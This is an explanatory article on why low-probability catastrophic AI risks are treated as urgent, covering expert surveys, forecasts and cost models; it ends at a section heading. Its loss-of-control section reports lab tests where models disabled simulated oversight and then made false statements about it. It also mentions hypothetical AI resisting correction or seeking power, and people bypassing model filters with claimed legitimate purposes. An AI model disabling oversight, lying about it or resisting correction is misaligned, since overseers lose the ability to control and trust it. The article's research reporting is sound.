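# Why low-probability catastrophic risks from advanced AI are treated as urgent, and why they are hard to regulate in advance

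## What counts as a low-probability catastrophic risk from AI?

A low-probability catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a small chance that very capable AI systems will cause mass death or damage on a comparable scale. No such disaster has happened, but some researchers, company heads and politicians think governments should act before anyone can demonstrate the danger. Others argue that the danger is imaginary, or that early rules will do more harm than good.

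The claim entered mainstream politics in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They are two of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Bengio acknowledged in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that the third, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, publicly disagreed. The organisers kept the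 statement short because people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, according to a preamble in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, cited the warning in her State of the Union speech and called for a global panel on AI similar to the UN's climate panel, the news agency ANSA (2023) reported.

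The sentence gives no probability and recommends no policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and someone who puts it above one in two could both sign it, yet they might agree on little else.

### Probability and expected loss

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so the number has to mean something other than a frequency. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, or how confident somebody is. It defines the scale with a lottery in which a blindfolded person draws one coupon from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence that person should have that the number will be 632 or lower. The same scale can describe confidence about a horse race, or about an event that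 will happen once or never.

Philosophers often explain degrees of belief through betting. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person believes in an event to degree *p* if *p* is the price at which that person would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. This works badly for the end of the world because the winner could not spend the prize. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

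A person's probability estimates must be consistent with each other. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance cannot give the death of at least a billion people only a 5% chance. But under the rules of probability alone, 0.1% and 50% are equally permissible estimates for extinction. Kaplan and Garrick quote a stricter view from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with exactly the same knowledge must assign the same probability. If Jaynes is right, experts who have read the same papers and still differ a hundredfold must have different background beliefs, or some of them are reasoning badly. Other theorists doubt that any well-founded number exists in such cases, a situation they call deep uncertainty.

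On the degree-of-belief view, an action can carry a risk even if the feared outcome is physically impossible. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom still counts the test as a risk in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, because people can only base decisions on what they know at the time.

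Analysts often compare risks by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Boslough (2019), reasoned this way about asteroids and arrived at an "insurance premium" of $1 billion a year. He assumed that an impact every few million years would kill a billion people. If "a few" means three, the expected loss is about 330 deaths a year, and the premium is roughly $3 million per expected death.

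An average of this kind leaves a good deal out. Suppose that one hazard is certain to kill 1,000 people this year, and that another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths either way:

1 × 1,000 = 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

People notice a hazard that kills every year, and they can count the victims, try a remedy and see whether the count falls. With a rare hazard, there may be no deaths to count and no smaller accident to serve as a warning. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, a century passes without one about 90% of the time, so a hundred quiet years are nearly as likely with the hazard as without it. Money spent on prevention also looks wasted, because in 999 years out of 1,000 the hazard kills nobody. No death is reversible, but if a mistake kills 1,000 people a year, a government can correct it after the first year, in a country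 that is otherwise intact. After a disaster that kills a million people at once, correction comes too late for them, and after one that kills everyone, nobody is left to correct anything. Bostrom concludes that trial and error cannot work for the worst risks.

For reasons like these, Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence. They preferred "probability *and* consequence", and defined a risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and the damage it would do. Paté-Cornell (2025), a risk analyst, likewise describes risk by the whole distribution of outcomes. In the example, the chance of more than 1,000 deaths is zero for the certain hazard and 1 in 1,000 for the rare one. Reducing each list to a single number hides this difference.

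No such list is complete. Critics of an American study of reactor safety objected that they feared accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the list should include an "other" category with its own probability, and that the absence of any unlisted accident so far is some evidence of how large that probability should be. They added that the alternatives to building reactors also have unlisted scenarios. Both points apply to AI. Much of the risk from systems that nobody has built yet may well fall under "other", and holding AI back also has unforeseen consequences.

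### Catastrophe, extinction and superintelligence

The amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe is partly a matter of convention. In writing about AI, the word usually suggests mass death, but legislators need an exact threshold and have set a lower one. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly specifies that the harm must come from a single incident. Fifty deaths is one twenty-thousandth of the million in the example above, so legislators and philosophers may have very different events in mind when they speak of catastrophic risk.

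An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea comes from Bostrom, who sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, everyone) and by whether the victims can recover. Existential risks affect everyone and allow no recovery. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever end would therefore qualify, even if it killed no one. A world war with conventional weapons, or a worldwide tyranny that lasted ten years, would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually rebuild.

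Many of the extinction scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in practically all intellectual tasks. No such system exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks one could arrive soon after AI reaches human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives these reasons: computer hardware is far faster than neurons, adding computing power is easier than growing a larger brain, and AI systems could help improve themselves.

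### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that people use AI to do deliberate harm, and the most common example is a biological weapon. An AI system can gather scattered information, plan laboratory steps and correct mistakes, which might give a novice some of the expertise that only specialists used to have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. It is less clear whether this makes real weapons easier to build. One trial with stand-in tasks found that AI helped substantially more than internet access alone, while earlier and smaller trials had found little or no effect. A catastrophe by this route assumes that somebody wants mass death, that a lack of knowledge is holding that person back, and that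 safeguards fail. Some experts doubt that knowledge is the main obstacle, since a novice would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. The failure of safeguards is more plausible, because researchers have got past a model's filters by claiming a legitimate purpose, and a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen without any person intending harm. It assumes that AI systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long plans, that they tend to use those abilities against human intentions, and that people deploy them where they can do serious damage. Such a tendency does not require malice or consciousness, because developers train a model on examples and cannot fully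 predict what it will learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a similarly mistaken goal might resist correction, because correction would interfere with the goal. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then produced false statements about having done so. Sceptics reply that AI will never acquire the abilities needed for loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked those abilities, but they also noted that the length of task an AI agent could complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements quickly go out of date.

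The two routes can overlap when a person deliberately sets up an AI system to escape control, out of malice or because they believe it should be free. Bengio's term "rogue AI" covers powerful systems that carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended the result.

### How low is "low"?

Each route needs several things to go wrong together, which helps explain why estimates differ so widely. Suppose someone gives each of the three conditions for loss of control a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability of all three is then 12.5%. For someone who gives each condition a 10% chance, it is 0.1%. A fivefold difference on each condition produces a 125-fold difference in the final estimate.

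Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Some sceptics put it near zero, some forecasters at around 1% or less, and some researchers above 10%. Hinton has given both 10% within twenty years and, at another time, more than 50%. MIRI's researchers expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, so they think "low-probability" misdescribes the problem. Their claim is conditional on superintelligence being built, though, so it may not conflict with a much lower estimate of the overall risk. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving in the next decade, and a 90% chance of then killing everyone, would put the chance of extinction from it in that period at 9%.

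The argument for urgency depends on the estimated probability of catastrophe. At 10% or more, it needs no unusual theory, since few people would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing, and the dispute becomes whether anyone should build such systems at all. At around 1%, the argument is more like the case for other expensive precautions and depends on what they cost and achieve. At one in a million or less, it rests almost entirely on the size of the loss and becomes hard to distinguish from a demand to guard against every imaginable disaster. Bengio argues that when experts disagree this much and the stakes are high, the disagreement itself is reason enough for more research into the risks; binding rules need further justification.

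### The argument for urgency

That longer argument has five premises:

1. The chance of a catastrophe from AI is not negligible.
2. The loss would be extreme and irreversible.
3. Action now can reduce the chance.
4. The action must come early, because it will be too late once the danger is plain.
5. The reduction in risk is worth what it costs.

A critic needs to refute only one of these premises. Someone can agree that the risk is 10% and still oppose a national law because companies abroad would keep building the same systems. Someone else can agree that rules would help but think they would be better if written in three years. The cost premise also depends on how much a policy reduces the risk. If a policy lowers a 1% risk to 0.9%, its cost has to be weighed against a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, and a 1% risk that no policy could change would justify no spending on prevention.

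The premise about probability raises the question of how far to trust estimates of an unprecedented event. If they deserve some trust, the next questions are how much effort a risk of 1% or less would justify, and whether the reasoning still holds when the probability is tiny and the imagined loss almost unlimited. If they deserve none, governments need a way to decide without them. The premise about timing leads to what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Legislators who accept the whole argument still have to write rules for abilities that no system yet has, and explain why AI should get the kind of precaution that governments take against some rare disasters and not others.

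## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

A widely quoted estimate puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. It comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The group asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It gave three versions of the question to different random sets of people.

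| What the researchers estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the version of the question without a time limit ran from 0% to 70%. About two thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

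The median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so cannot be more probable. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording can have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. The graduates gave much lower figures when they also saw the odds of some rare events.

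Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the standpoint of people who already fear extinction. If many sceptics did the same, the 5% estimate is too high. The audience at a public event at Harvard shows how much self-selection can raise an estimate. Asked almost the same question before the event began, its members gave a median somewhere between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

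In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to give higher estimates. This may be because people who are already worried study the subject more, or because studying it makes people worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. It surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, however skilled they were at machine learning.

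A researcher who gives a 5% chance of extinction when asked may rarely think about it otherwise. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". This is consistent with the 5% estimate, since a person can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. Opinion may also have shifted. In 2023, about 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions were worded differently, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

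Knowing how to build AI does not make researchers good at predicting its progress. In 2023 the researchers thought AI would need 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, which prompted the question in the title of *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). By then Jacob Tsimerman had announced, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that one reason was that Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked. The researchers' error about the speed of progress does not prove that they were wrong about the danger, but many forecasters think the danger depends on how fast AI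 advances.

### Forecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 88 superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting things like geopolitical events) and about 30 AI specialists spent months trying to persuade each other. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction in 2100, so they paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts instead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust all such forecasts, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they call this the best exercise of its kind.

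The organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The median specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them giving 12% or more and another quarter 0.25% or less.

Few people changed their minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 specialists and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger, as its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came down to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If they are right, months of argument about AI were unlikely to close the gap.

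The institute now questions a standing group of experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced. Narayanan is one of the colleagues. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In September the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models, as it reports in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The tournament of 2022 had used nearly the same definition, so the medians are roughly comparable:

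| Forecasters | Asked in | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts on the panel | 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
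| Four AI models | 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 experts gave lower estimates for 2050 and 2100 than the 2022 specialists, although AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime. The two groups were made up of different people, so this does not mean that anyone became less worried. The 2026 experts' median for 2050 is five times as high if AI progress is rapid as it is if progress is slow, and the rapid-progress figure equals the specialists' figure from 2022. Slow progress here means that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk is higher under rapid progress because governments and societies have less time to adapt.

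The probability of rapid progress is harder to estimate. The institute has asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario, which is different from asking how probable each scenario is. As a critic points out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers "30%", and so does someone who is only 51% sure.

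Forecasters consider smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Nearly any such event would pass the threshold in California's law on frontier models. By these forecasts, a catastrophe in roughly the legal sense is more likely than not.

The AI models' forecasts are harder to interpret. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, but nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100 against the outcome. Kauk asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied far less than the human researchers' had. However, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.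 Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models reached the figure independently, so treating their answers as 241 new estimates would mean counting the same human opinions again.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Some people who work on AI safety give much higher figures than the panels do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), supported the warning and wrote in a post, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers,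 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on 3 October 2026, Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, said the number was not meant to be precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that Irving does not expect anyone to resolve before it is too late to change course. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

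These figures cover different periods and conditions, so they cannot simply be averaged. At a constant yearly risk, 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, and 70% in three years is about 33% a year. Irving gives no date for the deaths, only a period of two to ten years in which human decisions will determine the outcome. Williams's figure is for a world without new rules, so it is not a forecast of what will happen if governments act.

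People also give estimates for different events. Those in the field use "p(doom)" for their personal probability of disaster, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, in an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Many people could survive such a disaster, but the Forecasting Research Institute describes a 25% estimate by Amodei as the probability of human extinction.

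Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero, given by Yann LeCun, to 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft an earlier Californian AI bill, raised his estimate from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. An article in The Lancet in October 2026 treated malicious use of AI as a threat of extinction this century but judged its likelihood low. The summary quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) gives no number.

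Insiders may have seen unreleased systems and weaknesses that outsiders cannot see, which is a reason to give their estimates more weight. But people who find the danger serious are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, where they spend their days with others who agree. Gowers, a mathematician who joined an AI safety institute's advisory panel because he did not know how worried to be, remarks that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles. The panel's experts gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 to an event that nine tenths of humanity could survive.

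### Carlsmith's calculation

Most of these figures come with no explanation of how they were reached. An exception is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
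|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with severe effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% |
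| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is very sensitive to premises 3 and 5. If both rise from 40% to 80%, the total becomes 20.6%, and if both fall to 20%, it becomes 1.3%, so two people who agree on every other premise could reach totals that differ by a factor of sixteen. Someone who is now certain that such systems are coming and that companies will want to deploy them would set premises 1 and 2 to 100%, which brings the total to 9.9% even if alignment looks no harder than it did in 2021. Carlsmith called his figure highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He mainly hoped that setting out the steps would give people something specific to argue about.

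A chain like this can understate the risk. It covers only AI systems that seek power because of flawed goals, so it leaves out misuse, and it also leaves out anything that happens after 2070. Cautious people also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and mild doubts about each step greatly lower the final probability. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%.

Steps that share a cause need particular care. Suppose that two of them depend on how hard alignment is. If it is hard, each has a 70% chance, if it is easy each has a 10% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. Taken alone, each step has a 40% chance, and multiplying gives 16%. The right answer is 25%, because the bad cases come together:

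0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25

Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, since he asks how likely each premise is *given* the earlier ones. In the example, someone who learned that one step had happened should raise the probability of the other from 40% to 62.5%. People find such adjustments hard, which is why Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns against simply multiplying guessed probabilities. One step can also make another less likely, in which case multiplying the unadjusted probabilities gives too high a result. For example, a trillion dollars of damage would alarm every government on earth, which might make premise 5 less likely than it seems in isolation.

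Chains can overstate the risk in other ways too. If the author has overlooked a necessary step, the estimate is too high because it omits a factor that would have lowered it. Small overestimates also compound, so if each of the six probabilities is a fifth too high, the product is about three times too high. The method does not inherently push estimates up or down, so a reader has to check each step.

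### Doubt about one's own argument

Very low probability estimates are harder to trust than moderate ones because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one.

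Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is all that an expert's calculation can supply. P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument is flawed. Suppose that a careful report puts a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose too that such reports contain a serious flaw one time in a thousand, and that even then the disaster has only a one-in-a-thousand chance:

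0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

An estimate that one argument in a thousand is flawed is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail in its theory, its model of the particular case or its arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

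Doubt about an argument should raise a very low estimate of risk. A flaw in the argument could have made the estimate too high or too low, but if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. For the same reason, doubt should lower estimates close to 100%, while a moderate estimate could be well off in either direction. Under the formula, arguments for safety can still provide some reassurance, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all of them have failed.

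In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. If that number already allows for the forecaster's fallibility, it needs no correction. But suppose it rests on a single line of reasoning that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the chance of extinction would be 1% if it were wrong. The total chance is then about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 10% falls only to 9.1%. An estimate of 95% falls to 86% if the reasoning has the same 10% chance of being wrong and the chance of extinction would then be 5%.

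So a sceptic who says the risk is "practically zero" has a heavier burden of proof than one who says 1%. But the formula does not by itself show that the risk is large. If the chance of extinction given a flaw is one in 100,000 instead of 1%, the total is only about two in a million, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between those two chances.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these estimates. They do not object to academics making forecasts or to companies relying on them, but a state must be able to justify its rules to the people those rules burden, such as those who would lose access to openly released AI models. An estimate alone is not a justification. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence.

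In their view, there are only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is induction, which relies on past cases, as when an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers. No suitable cases exist for human extinction from AI. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents reveal very little about whether people can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

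Deduction relies on a trusted theory. It works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which there is no such theory. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will reach human level from how many calculations a human brain performs, but that involves much shakier assumptions and doesn't address whether people could control it.

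That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the written explanations from the 2022 tournament and found only the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how things would go wrong.

A good track record, normally a reason to trust a forecaster, is of little use for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The rival would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If the two forecast different sets of events, reliably showing who was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. If they forecast the same events, luck would largely cancel out and roughly 100,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could collect.

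They also suspect that the estimates are too high. AI research attracts people who expect AI to transform the world, and forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction. Under one popular scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives a penalty that no later forecast can offset, so anyone unsure between a low and a high figure has a reason to choose the high one. These arguments don't show how large the error is, and the true figure could be half the stated one or a thousandth of it.

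*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) already contained a reply to part of this case. Engineers had warned of disaster before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, although they had no large statistical trials to draw on. The essay treats their evidence as different in degree from the evidence on AI, since risk managers constantly work with rough, disputed probabilities taken from expert opinion. They have no alternative when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. Carlsmith similarly argues that people's actions amount to bets about the future, whether or not they write down the odds.

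This reply shows that some judgement of likelihood is unavoidable, but not that a published median is a good one. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that averaging does not help if the guessers share a bias. On the evidence so far, the surveys and panels cannot establish whether the risk is closer to 0.5% or 5%. They do show that many informed people, including some with excellent records on other questions, think a catastrophe is neither impossible nor certain. Whether this uncertainty is itself a reason to act is a separate question.

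Better questions could make the estimates more useful. Davila Montenegro asks forecasters to state their assumptions and say what observations would change their minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk might be over five years, rather than giving a single number for doom. Each expert assessed only the risks they knew about. Near-term forecasts can also be checked, though the result depends on definitions. In early June 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released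 them.

None of this fully meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a government explain itself to the people it restricts. A step-by-step argument comes closer than a bare percentage, because a citizen who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the premise that seems wrong.

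## Why would a risk of one per cent or less justify a large effort?

Suppose that, if nobody took any precautions, AI would have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years. *Big Bang, Low Bar* uses its title as a slogan for the principle that the larger the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. This principle doesn't specify how much to spend on precautions, but governments already have ways of judging rare hazards. They compare the cost of a precaution with the value of the lives it would save, and they limit the risk that an industry may impose on the public. Another approach, more familiar from medicine, is to consider whether the people exposed to a danger have agreed to it.

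### What a small reduction in risk is worth

American agencies value safety measures by finding out how much people will pay to reduce their own chance of dying. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers can ask people directly, or look at what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and this sum is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

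The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), valuing a life at a round $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to the person who faces it, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the United States, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to between 5% and 6% of GDP per person a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he adds that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

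The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, which no policy can promise. To find out how much to spend on a partial reduction, Jones imagines a person with income *y* who spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as *x* rises. The person wants to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

where u(c) is the benefit of consuming *c*, V is the value of the life that remains afterwards, and β is a discount for having to wait for it. Spending should rise until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival:

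u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

The left side is the benefit of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the reduction in risk from one more dollar of safety spending. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by u′(c)c turns the dollar amounts into shares of income. If *s* is the share that goes to safety, then

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, in which case 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption, and $10 million divided by $56,000 is about 180. So:

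0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

When *s* is this small, s/(1 − s) is almost the same as *s*, so under the formula, safety spending should be about 1.8% of income.

### Jones's full model

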